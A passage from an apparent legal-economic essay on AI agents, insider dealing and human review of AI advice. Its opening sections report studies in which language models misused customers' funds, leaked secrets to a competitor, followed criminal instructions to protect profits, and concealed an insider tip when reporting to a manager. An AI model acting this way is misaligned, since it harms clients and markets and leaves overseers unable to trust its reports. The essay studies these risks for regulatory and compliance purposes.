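Researchers at the Bank of Italy (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) built on Apollo's method to study a different offence, the misuse of customers' money. In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, they asked 12 models to play the chief executive of a firm that trades seashells for its customers, a disguised version of the collapsed crypto exchange FTX. The firm's own trading division cannot repay a loan due the next day and asks to borrow $150,000 of customers' money. The researchers told each model that the money belongs to the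 customers and that the firm may use it only for their orders. They also told it to maximise revenue, which will stop if the firm closes.

The model can refuse, send half or send everything. Biancotti and colleagues counted any payment as misuse. They ran the basic scenario 500 times per model, so the standard error is at most about two percentage points.

| Model | Runs in which it misused customers' money |
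| --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 10% |
| gpt-4-turbo | 41% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 47% |
| claude-3.5-sonnet | 76% |
| o1-mini | 98% |
| gpt-4o | 100% |

OpenAI released two closely related models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in the same month, but one misused the money in a tenth of runs and the other in nearly all of them. A bank that has tested one model therefore knows little about how a cheaper model from the same family, or a later version installed by the supplier, will behave.

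The team then varied seven features of the story, such as the size of the loan, the chief executive's attitude to risk and the regulation of the industry. Each feature had three settings, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and the team ran each model 25 times on every combination. They used logistic regression to estimate how each setting changed the odds of misuse (the probability of misuse divided by the probability of refusal). A setting that halved the odds would lower a misuse rate of 76 per cent to 61 per cent, and a rate of 10 per cent to 5 per cent.

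Models misused the money less often when the instructions described severe penalties for doing so. AI systems cannot go to prison, which Manabat argues makes them different from human insiders, but a description of punishment can still change what they do, presumably because of what they learned from human writing.

Mentioning internal auditors had the opposite effect on most models. The version of *Chat Bankman-Fried?* (2025) published by the Bank of Italy suggests that the models may have expected the auditors to check profits, not legality. The researchers tried several other descriptions of good governance, but none worked as intended on most models. A compliance department that adds "your decisions are subject to audit" to a system's instructions could unknowingly make the system's behaviour worse.

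The scenario was designed to set the revenue goal against the law, and small changes in wording affected the answers. The rates in the table are therefore useful for comparing models in this one situation, but they are not forecasts.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied leaks more directly in 2025. According to Manabat, it placed 16 models in fictional companies where they could read all the email and send messages without human approval. In one scenario, set at a military contractor, the models had access to secret blueprints. When their assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction, many passed secrets to a competitor at least some of the time. Anthropic had written the scenario so that leaking seemed to be the only way to protect the goal.

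*I must delete the evidence* (April 2026) tested 16 models and found that 12 followed criminal instructions in at least half of the runs when told to protect a company's profits. The other four, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resisted. However, a model also named Claude 3.5 Sonnet misused customers' money in three-quarters of the runs in the Italian study, so good behaviour in one scenario evidently does not carry over to another. Neither study tested insider dealing. A bank that wants to know how its own agent would treat a merger tip would have to test that directly, with invented tips and no connection to the market.

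### Whose trade it is in EU law

Suppose an investment fund's AI agent searches the internet for news and finds a draft of the appliance maker's announcement in an unsecured online folder. It buys shares, and nobody at the fund has read the draft. An AI system is not a legal person, so MAR's ban on insider dealing cannot apply to the agent itself. Poelzig and Dittrich argue that the ban applies to whoever uses the system, and they reach that result in three steps:

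1. **The trade.** A company answers for trades that employees make on its behalf, and the same should hold for a system it uses in their place. The fund has therefore bought the shares.
2. **Possession.** Article 8 of MAR covers anyone who "possesses" inside information and does not expressly require that a person knows it. It is not enough that the draft was available online. Once the system has processed it as input, the user possesses it.
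3. **Use.** Since its *Spector Photo Group* judgment of 2009, the Court of Justice has presumed that somebody who possesses inside information and trades has used it. The user may try to prove otherwise.

In their view, the answer must come from EU law, because MAR is meant to impose the same rules in every member state. The second step also protects much legitimate research. If the fund's system had counted cars in satellite pictures and inferred that a supermarket chain's sales were falling, that conclusion would normally not be inside information, even if nobody else had reached it, because it would be output the system produced from data that anyone could lawfully obtain.

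At the third step, a human trader can rebut the presumption by showing that she had planned the purchase weeks before she heard the news. The user of a large neural network can hardly ever rebut it, because he usually cannot reconstruct why the network bought. Poelzig and Dittrich fear that this would amount to a ban on the most capable systems, which they consider useful because such systems bring information into prices faster.

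### Compliance by design and its critics' best arguments

A large bank nearly always possesses inside information somewhere, but Article 9(1) of the Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) lets it keep trading if its internal arrangements effectively ensure that the people deciding on the trade do not have that information. Poelzig and Dittrich would extend this protection to companies that use AI and, by analogy, to individuals, whom the provision does not mention. Under their proposal, a user who had taken reasonable technical measures to keep inside information out of the system would not have broken the ban on insider dealing, even if the system traded on some anyway. Whether the measures were reasonable would depend on the state of the art, the risk and the cost.

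This "compliance by design" defence has the practical advantage that a court would not have to establish what happened inside a neural network. It could instead examine access rights, internal rules and staff training, which are the kinds of measure Poelzig and Dittrich list.

The proposal fits the purpose of Article 9(1) better than its wording. The article requires the bank's arrangements to "effectively ensure" that the decision-maker did not possess the information, but the extended defence matters only when the system did process it. Poelzig and Dittrich reply that, even with human traders, a company with adequate precautions is not held responsible for an employee who gets around them.

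But that employee can still face punishment. If a trader at a bank steals a deal file and buys shares, the bank may be excused and the trader convicted. If an AI agent does the same, there is no trader to convict, and the proposed analogy would also excuse the individual who ran the agent. Nobody would then be responsible for the losses of the people who sold their shares too cheaply.

A user who takes poor precautions may also escape punishment. The trade then counts as a violation, but penalties generally require fault, and Poelzig and Dittrich accept that intent or negligence may be impossible to prove if no human could predict what the system would do. This seems too generous to the user, because a court could find it negligent to connect a trading agent to a folder of merger documents even if no one could have predicted the particular trade.

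A harder problem is that none of the listed measures requires anyone to monitor the system in use. A fund could set up good barriers in January, never open the logs, and still rely on the defence in November. A court could close this gap by treating regular monitoring as part of the state of the art. Poelzig and Dittrich give this reading some support, since they would adapt the organisational rules for trading firms with guidance from the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight. The defence looks fair if it requires continuing supervision, but without that condition it would reward a user who prepared carefully and then stopped paying attention.

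### Virtu and the American duty to keep control

People disagree about how urgent this is. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders don't expect fully agentic ones soon, partly because of the danger of rogue agents. Democratic members of a House committee have nevertheless pressed the SEC for its views on agentic trading at retail brokerages, as Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports.

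No reported US case had dealt with insider trading by or through an AI model when Michael and colleagues wrote in July 2026. US law generally requires a breach of a duty of trust or confidence and scienter, an intent to deceive, for insider trading liability. Michael and colleagues expect the SEC to look for scienter in the people around the model. It could ask who approved the data sources, whether anyone knew the sources contained inside information, how the firm set the permissions and whether a person reviewed the output.

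That approach works if an employee knowingly connected the model to a deal file, but less well if nobody knew. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction, Hall asks in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* what could replace scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. Volkova (2026) reports in *Reed bill seeks clearer federal insider trading rules* that a bill from Senator Jack Reed would expressly prohibit certain trading by people who possess material non-public information.

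Financial firms have a more immediate reason to be careful. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires broker-dealers to maintain and enforce policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of inside information, and investment advisers have a similar duty. The SEC can act on a breach without proving that anyone traded on it.

The SEC brought such a case against Virtu Americas, a broker-dealer that traded for itself and also executed orders for large institutions. According to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), from at least January 2018 to April 2019 the firm lacked reasonable safeguards to stop its own traders from seeing customers' orders, including names, prices and volumes. Tiger Brokers' *Virtu, a large market maker, to pay $2.5 million SEC fine* quotes the SEC as saying that employees could open the data with a "widely known and frequently shared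 generic user name and password". Investment Executive reports that the SEC also alleged Virtu had not tracked who looked at the data and so could not tell whether traders had used it.

The SEC sued Virtu Americas and its parent company on 12 September 2023. Among other charges, it accused both companies of making misleading statements about their information barriers (SEC 2023). The court entered a final consent judgment on 2 December 2025. Virtu Americas agreed to a $2.5 million penalty and an order not to violate Section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims against the firm and all claims against the parent company.

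The failure alleged in the Virtu case would be easy to repeat with an AI assistant, although the case did not involve AI and a settlement sets no precedent. Many AI systems connect to a company's files through a single technical account that can open everything. If the log shows only that "the assistant" read the merger file, the firm cannot tell on whose behalf. The SEC said Virtu had the same problem. Virtu said the exposure coincided with moving an acquired business into a back-office database, and connecting a new AI tool is a similar change. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) adds that what a firm discloses about its information barriers must match the access people actually have. A bank that tells clients its deal teams work separately should therefore check that its assistant does not give one team access to another's files.

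Manabat thinks the existing rules are insufficient and wants firms to adopt written policies on AI and insider trading. Michael and colleagues are less worried about gaps because a reasonableness standard can apply to new tools, though they concede that there is no agreed checklist. For broker-dealers, Virtu supports Michael and colleagues' view. Section 15(g) doesn't cover an appliance maker, so Manabat's advice may be more useful there, even though the article concentrates on financial firms. Listed companies in the United States must already disclose whether they have an insider trading policy, and file it if they do. Careful wording matters because in *SEC v. Panuwat* a court treated a company's broad policy as evidence of an employee's duty not to trade in similar companies.

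### What a human approver adds

An access control can block only information that somebody has already marked as restricted. When the oven division's largest customer emails asking to leave, the message arrives in an ordinary sales mailbox, and the buy-back agent may have permission to read sales data. No barrier then stops the agent from changing its orders in response. A person who has to approve those orders could at least ask why the agent has suddenly proposed halving its purchases.

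The approver may not get a useful answer from the agent. Manabat notes that Apollo's researchers knew which share to watch because they had planted the tip themselves, whereas a real supervisor would not know that a tip existed. The agent's explanation is also weak evidence, because GPT-4 usually hid the tip when it explained the trade to its manager in that experiment. A log of the documents the agent retrieved would help the approver more, as would a rule that each unusual order must cite public information that supports it.

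An approver who knew the company's secrets would recognise a suspicious order at once. But Article 9(1) protects a company only if the people who influence a trade do not possess the inside information. If she approves an order while knowing about the merger, the company may lose the protection that the barriers were meant to secure. She can safely do little more than block orders, and even a refusal can reveal something. In the Carnegie case, the ban on selling could make the email precise. A bank should therefore leave such vetoes to a small compliance team that gives no reasons.

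Human approval is more useful for preventing leaks. MAR allows people to pass on inside information in the normal course of their work, and somebody has to decide what that covers. When a new adviser joins the oven sale, software can show him the timetable and withhold the price, but only once the general counsel has decided that he should have that access. Somebody also has to decide whether an agent may email a document outside the company, which is why the power to send messages without approval mattered so much in Anthropic's test.

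Having a person approve orders also lets a court examine whether that person took care, when the compliance-by-design defence might otherwise leave no one to examine. This is fair to the approver only if she had a real chance to check the orders. If an agent places 300 orders a day, one person working eight hours without breaks has 96 seconds for each. The firm would have to let routine orders through under the access controls and send the approver only exceptions, such as orders far above the agent's usual size.

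## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Even an approver with plenty of time may approve out of habit. Experimenters can tell habit from judgement because they know which advice is wrong, often having planted the errors themselves. The gap between how often a person accepts right advice and how often they accept wrong advice roughly measures how much judgement they exercise. The gap is 0 percentage points for someone who approves everything and 100 for someone with perfect judgement, who accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong.

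### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They report differences in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual results.

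People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, people with AI would average 6.4 points more than people alone and 2.3 points less than the better of the two alone.

The combination showed a loss when people had to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and a slight gain when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Drafting an announcement is a creative task, while deciding whether to publish or delay it is a choice between options. So the legal scholars want a person at the step where combinations have, on average,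 done worse. Their argument is about responsibility, so a loss of accuracy doesn't refute it, but keeping a person responsible may make decisions less accurate.

Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but adding people made the result worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. The likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

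Nobody knows which case disclosure work resembles, because FilingLoop and similar tests have no human baseline. AI has also improved greatly since June 2023, so it is presumably better alone on more tasks now. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

### Accepting wrong advice

More recent experiments use chatbots. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give wrong answers to some of the puzzles. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, participants in the first experiment who consulted it followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. This gap of only 13 points suggests that they followed it much more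 from habit than from judgement. Compared with people who had no chatbot, they scored 25 points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. This is relevant to a general counsel who has an hour to respond to a leak. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent. Among people who used the chatbot regularly, it cut accuracy from 80 to 71 per cent when the chatbot was right, and from 20 to 12 per cent when it was wrong. Haste made people worse at the puzzles, but there was no reliable sign that it made them less selective about the advice. An accurate chatbot made up for much of the lost accuracy.

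Participants were also more confident in their answers when they had the chatbot, and they were equally confident whether it was right or wrong. An approver's confidence is therefore weak evidence that she has checked anything. Familiarity with AI does not seem to prevent this overconfidence. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes research in which people who used ChatGPT did better but overestimated their performance, and those who knew more about AI overestimated it more. Helleringer and Möslein's advice to train directors may still be sound, but training in how AI works is probably not enough.

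AI advice may mislead managers as easily as it misleads other people. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price, then either consulted ChatGPT or talked to their peers, and forecast again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to peers made more cautious and more accurate forecasts. However, everyone forecast the same share one month ahead, and if its price had soared that month, the optimistic forecasts would have looked more accurate. The rise in confidence is therefore a more reliable finding than the loss of accuracy.

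### A better tool and less effort

If a tool is nearly always right, checking it seems a waste of time. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, turns this into a small formal model. A recruiter can take the trouble to find out the right answer, and does so only if the AI's advice leaves enough doubt. Suppose the trouble of checking a file feels as bad as a 10 per cent risk of error. The recruiter then checks every file for which the risk is 15 per cent. When better software lowers the risk to 5 per cent, the checking stops and the errors in those files rise from none to 5 per cent. (The model assumes that checking always gives the right answer.)

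Dell’Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so Dell’Acqua knew which candidates were good enough. The recruiters knew how accurate their tool was, practised with it on eight applications and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. These are the estimates for the 32 applications that counted:

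| Tool's accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tool | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the better tool clearly made less effort, spending about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one. It is much less clear that they were also less accurate, because the difference between 75 and 74 per cent could easily be chance. The difference in accuracy is borderline significant only when measured on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident the recruiters were.

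Popular accounts have overstated this finding. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Dell'Acqua's figures show that recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI.

The same table also contains evidence of the opposite fault, overruling good advice. Recruiters with the 85 per cent tool overruled it in about a quarter of cases, and their accuracy was 11 points lower than if they had always followed it. Those with the near-perfect tool overruled it in 15 per cent of cases, almost always wrongly. Experienced recruiters gained less from the near-perfect tool than the others did (11 points against 17), but seemed to gain more from the weak one. A company that appoints a veteran lawyer as approver, rather than someone less experienced,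 may therefore get better decisions if its system is mediocre but worse ones if it is excellent.

An issuer would have little reason to buy worse software, because a weaker tool finds fewer facts and even a more alert reviewer can't make up for facts she never sees.

### Auditors who discount the machine

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, found that auditors proposed smaller corrections when evidence against a client came from their firm's AI system rather than a human specialist, even though auditors have strong legal reasons to take such evidence seriously. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail.

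The participants were 170 auditors from the four largest firms, with about four years' experience on average. They reviewed a fictional bank's reserve for bad loans. Their own firm's evidence suggested that the reserve was too small and that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank had valued its collateral using only the two most favourable of three property price indices, and it didn't want to change anything. All the auditors saw identical evidence, but half read that it came from their firm's valuation specialists and half that it came from an AI system called Amadeus.

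The source of the evidence affected auditors' corrections when the bank's own method looked orderly and relied on market data. They proposed an average correction of $19.8 million if they believed the evidence came from people, and $11.2 million if they believed it came from AI. When the bank relied on its loan officers' judgement, the figures were $22.1 million and $19.9 million, a difference that could be due to chance.

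Auditors in both groups agreed to a similar extent that their firm considered the source credible, so the gap probably wasn't due to a belief that the firm had less confidence in the AI. However, the pattern is statistically significant only when the analysis excludes 29 people who misremembered key facts of the case. Only 4 per cent of the auditors had used AI on an audit, so greater familiarity with AI may since have changed how auditors respond to it. Gies College of Business (2025) reports on a newer study by two of the researchers, in which the way a firm described its AI's ability to adapt influenced how much auditors relied on it.

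The puzzle-solvers accepted too much advice and the auditors too little. The auditors may have resisted the advice because acting on it meant a dispute with a client. If so, people making disclosure decisions could be too ready to accept advice that information is not price-sensitive, which spares them work, and too reluctant to accept advice that it must be published. Both errors would lead a company to stay silent. For example, the general counsel of the kitchen-appliance maker might well discount an alert about a lost customer if the sales director answered it with a spreadsheet of replacement orders.

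### Thinking first, and waiting

Several design choices are meant to make people think before they agree with an AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, and for each one picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in three-quarters of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

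The three designs worked about equally well. Together they had these results for the choice of ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced to think |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed a wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced thinking cut the acceptance of wrong suggestions by a quarter, but participants who had never seen a suggestion were still right nearly twice as often on the same questions. Overall accuracy barely changed. An extra 19 points on a quarter of the questions should have raised it by nearly 5 points, so people probably lost some right answers by doubting good suggestions. With an AI that errs once in twenty cases, forced thinking could do more harm than good, unless accepting a wrong suggestion is far more harmful than rejecting a correct one.

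Participants found the forced designs more complex. They also tended to do worst on the AI's errors when they trusted it most and liked using it. A company that chooses between two review screens by asking its staff which they prefer may therefore pick the one with which they catch fewer mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to a related problem with chatbots, which people prefer and trust more when they are flattering.

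Recording a view before consulting AI appears to have failed in at least one experiment. Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that every manager in the Nvidia experiment made a private forecast before consulting anybody, yet those who then used ChatGPT still moved towards a worse forecast. The record is still useful because a court or a supervisor can compare the first view with the final one and see whether the AI changed the person's mind.

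### Explanations and written reasons

Across the 106 experiments, neither an explanation nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Buçinca and colleagues' participants were given explanations and still followed 64 per cent of the wrong suggestions. Many people seem to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists similar shortcuts. Users take fluent prose or citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced programmers assume that an AI agent will do what its plan describes. The same problem affects disclosure committee briefings that support each relevant fact with a quotation. The quotation helps only if somebody opens the contract and reads the surrounding clauses. Otherwise, an easily produced explanation may make a wrong assessment more persuasive.

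A company can also require written reasons for accepting or rejecting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists this as a technique that reduces over-reliance, but warns that too much friction adds to people's mental load and can lower their performance. It is uncertain how much written reasons achieve by themselves, since Buçinca and colleagues did not test them. The form should ask for a reason either way, because reviewers will probably agree with the system more readily if they can do so with one click but must write a paragraph to overrule it.

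### Pay, feedback and planted errors

The largest improvement comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pay or feedback | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Pay and feedback | 92% | 58% | 35 points |

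People became more willing to reject bad advice and slightly more willing to accept good advice, so their judgement improved. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. When the chatbot was wrong, the paid group solved 46 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 64 per cent when they worked without it. The experiment combined pay with feedback, so we cannot tell which of them caused the improvement.

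An issuer can pay reviewers to be careful, but it can seldom give them quick feedback. A general counsel who wrongly dismisses an alert may not find out for months, if ever. The company could give faster feedback by mixing invented files with known answers into the real ones and telling the reviewer afterwards how she did. Airport security does something similar when it inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Shaw and Nave's result supports this approach only indirectly, because their participants received feedback on every answer and a reviewer would receive it on only a few.

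Somebody has to write convincing planted files, and the reviewer loses time on them. The company also has to make sure that an invented profit warning doesn't end up on a real insider list or reach an employee who believes it and sells shares.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Reviewers have more time for each file if they see only the ones the AI is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this kind of division of work. The model got 46 of 122 low-confidence questions right and 76 wrong, so human help should have been most valuable on these questions. When people saw the model's two leading answers, they did much better on the 46 questions the model had got right. On the other 76, they gained almost nothing and adopted wrong answers more often than not.

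Another version split each question into smaller ones, which people answered without seeing the model's answers, and it did not produce the same lopsided pattern. For a doubtful customer file, the system could ask a lawyer whether the letter ends the contract, and ask the sales director whether other buyers could replace the orders before the year ends. Neither would see the estimated effect on the share price before answering.

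There is still little evidence that dividing the work between people and AI in advance helps. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis tested it, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could be due to chance. The main drawback of sending only uncertain cases to people is that nobody checks the cases the model gets wrong with high confidence.

### Ten thousand documents

Suppose a company searches 10,000 documents, of which 20 are price-sensitive. Its tool flags 18 of the 20, together with 5 per cent of the other 9,980, which is 499. The reviewer receives 517 flags, and only 3.5 per cent of them are right. At five minutes each, they take 43 hours to read. After two dozen false alarms in a row, she may not read the next one very carefully. If she wrongly dismisses a fifth of the true flags, the 20 documents end up as follows:

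- **Found:** 18 × 0.8 = 14.4
- **Flagged but dismissed:** 18 × 0.2 = 3.6
- **Never flagged:** 2

The company has a capable tool and a human in the loop, and it still misses more than a quarter of its price-sensitive documents.

The reviewer rejects good advice, as the auditors did, when she dismisses a true flag. By treating all 9,483 unflagged documents as harmless, the company accepts the tool's wrong advice about two of them. Forced pauses and a recorded first view are meant to stop people from accepting bad advice, so they may do little to prevent the 3.6 wrong dismissals. A 30-second wait for each flag would also add more than four hours to the work.

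Pay and feedback are more promising ways to reduce this loss. They lowered the rejection of correct advice in Shaw and Nave's experiment from about 12 to 8 per cent, a cut of just over a third. The table applies that cut to the reviewer and compares it with three other changes. In each case, the reviewer dismisses a fifth of the true flags unless the change affects that share.

| Change | Found, out of 20 | Extra reading |
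| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.4 | – |
| Pay, and feedback from 20 planted files | 15.7 | 2 hours |
| A second person reads every dismissed flag | 17.3 | about 42 hours |
| The tool also flags the 500 documents it was least sure about, including one of the missing two | 15.2 | 42 hours |
| The reviewer reads 500 unflagged documents at random | 14.5 | 42 hours |

The second reader helps most, but the figure assumes that her mistakes are independent of the first reader's. She should therefore not know what the first reader decided, and her pile should include some flags that the first reader accepted. The second reading adds little if both readers trust the same reassuring sentence in a contract.

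Checking a random sample of what the tool left out hardly helps when the missing documents are so rare. A sample of 500 from the 9,483 unflagged documents has only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of the two missing ones. Sending uncertain cases to people is better, provided the missing documents are among them. If they are not, the company needs another source, such as a salesman who knows that the customer has stopped returning his calls.

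To learn how much the tool misses, the company can also plant known price-sensitive documents among the 10,000 before the search. If the tool overlooks five of 20 planted documents, the company knows it has a problem, although this doesn't find the missing two. The company can test the reviewer in the same way by planting such files among the flags. With only 20 planted files the result is rough, because a reviewer who dismisses a fifth of true flags on average could easily dismiss two or six of the 20.

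Recording a first view is more useful at the next step, when the disclosure committee assesses the documents that the reviewer has kept. The risk there is that the system wrongly recommends against disclosure and the committee agrees. If only a few dozen documents remain, it takes little extra work for each member to write down a view before anyone sees the recommendation.

### Rare decisions with real consequences

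Participants in laboratory experiments see AI errors often. Buçinca and colleagues' AI was wrong on every fourth question, in sessions of about 15 minutes. A general counsel may handle only a few price-sensitive events a year and use a system for months before she sees it make a serious mistake. Dell'Acqua's results suggest that people make less effort when an AI has a good record, so she may be less attentive than the experiments indicate, but none of them lasted long enough to show this. Lenders and analysts who work with AI every day can provide some of the missing evidence.

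The stakes also differ, and it isn't obvious what effect this has. A possible fine of 2 per cent of turnover gives people more reason to be careful than a 20-cent bonus does, but also more reason to do whatever is easiest to defend afterwards, which may be to follow the system.

Most of the experiments also need a right answer so that researchers can count mistakes. Puzzles and questions about carbohydrate content have one. Whether a reasonable investor would use a piece of news is often open to dispute at the time, and the later price does not settle it. The auditors faced a problem of this kind, so the experiment shows that they gave the AI less weight but not what the correct adjustment would have been.

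Laboratory tasks probably understate how well people decide, because the participants mostly saw the same material as the AI. A finance director may also know that the chief executive of the largest customer has just resigned, or that the author of a letter is less angry than it sounds. If she often has such knowledge, disclosure decisions may be more like the task with bird pictures than the one with hotel reviews. Disclosure committees also discuss their decisions, and in the Nvidia experiment discussion with peers improved the forecasts.

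A company could test its own committee with invented files. For example, it could spread 40 of them over a year of ordinary meetings, with the system's recommendation wrong in ten. The difference between how often the committee accepted right and wrong recommendations would be a rough figure, but it would describe the people who actually make the decisions. Financial supervisors who doubt that having people approve each output achieves much might find this figure more informative than a year of signed approvals.

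## AI at work in finance and in listed companies

Lenders who use AI decide similar cases every day and see within months which borrowers are repaying. Their records can show whether a person with the final say improves on a model's recommendations when real money is at stake.

### Loan officers with the final say

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, the company let an AI model decide every application. A cap on interest rates then made it harder to offset a high risk with a high rate, and the model rejected so many applicants that the business could not grow as planned. The company hired new loan officers and gave them the final say.

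The model analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and decides. For loans that the company approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues calculated:

**officer's contribution = (profit on the officer's terms − profit on the model's terms) ÷ amount lent**

The officers' average contribution was about −0.5 per cent, or a loss of 1,500 yuan on a loan of 300,000. Yet they did better than the model in 52 per cent of cases, so they must have lost more on their bad decisions than they gained on their good ones. Results varied widely, spanning more than 6 percentage points across the middle half of the loans.

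The loan officers added most when they recorded concrete facts that the model could not easily learn from data, such as how the applicant's supply chain worked, whether the family would help with repayment, or why somebody was suing the applicant. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or did not know the industry. They also did worse at peak hours, in the half-hour before dinner, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet a weekly target. Complicated applications harmed their performance more than tiredness did.

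In July 2024, the company began explicitly counting the default rate of past loans when evaluating its officers. After that, the information officers gathered improved their decisions more, and most of the problems with incentives and personal connections shrank. But complexity and tiredness did more harm than before, presumably because the officers had more to think about. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers also judged advice better once they received pay and feedback. The Chinese data suggest that such incentives work less well when a reviewer has too many files, so an issuer that pays for careful review should also limit how much each person reviews.

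The average loss of 0.5 per cent is less certain than it looks. The calculation covers only approved loans, so it leaves out the benefit when an officer refused a bad loan that the model had recommended. The profit on the model's terms is also hypothetical, since nobody can observe how a borrower would have repaid a different loan. This matters a great deal because the model had recommended rejecting 61 per cent of the loans that the officers approved. The findings about comments and Fridays are correlations, and officers may write more about borrowers who were better risks to begin with.

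*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in American-style car lending. Loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate than loans underwritten by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complex ones. This weakens the case for the common proposal to automate the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people. However, the experiment did not test how people perform with the algorithm's advice.

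### Encouraging people to disagree

Loan officers may use AI advice better if their employer encourages them to question it. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University. Loan officers who were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically made more accurate and fairer decisions than when they accepted them automatically. An issuer could give its disclosure reviewers the same instruction at almost no cost, but it might help them less because they seldom get the feedback that loan officers do.

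In an earlier experiment, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), the researchers worked with a platform that scores business customers for suppliers who let them pay later. The platform's neural network predicts which customers will pay late and recommends a credit limit. Half of the suppliers, chosen at random, got a slider for moving the limit up or down, with on-screen instructions to adjust it using their expertise and private information.

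*Machine + Man*, a 2019 draft, reports an experiment covering 428 suppliers and nearly 500,000 customers. Suppliers with the slider departed from the recommendations more than before, and their customers' payment defaults fell by 13 per cent more than those of the other suppliers' customers. Almost all the improvement came from customers that were private companies without social media accounts. For private companies that had accounts, suppliers with the slider did no better than the rest, which suggests that the model already had most of what the suppliers knew about those companies.

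The draft also reports that suppliers with the slider accepted more late payment from customers that several suppliers were competing for. Their total orders rose more than the control group's, so they may have accepted the risk deliberately to win business. A model trained only to avoid late payment would score that choice as a mistake. Similarly, in disclosure, a system trained only to predict price moves does not account for the harm that an early announcement could do to a negotiation.

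The usual reading of the experiment is that people improve a model when they can add what they know. *Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the paper, questions this. Before the experiment, the suppliers had already departed from the recommended limits by more than 50 per cent on average, so the slider may only have reminded them that they could. They also made their largest changes for new customers, whom they should have known least. Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate new customers thoroughly and that the model has little data on them.

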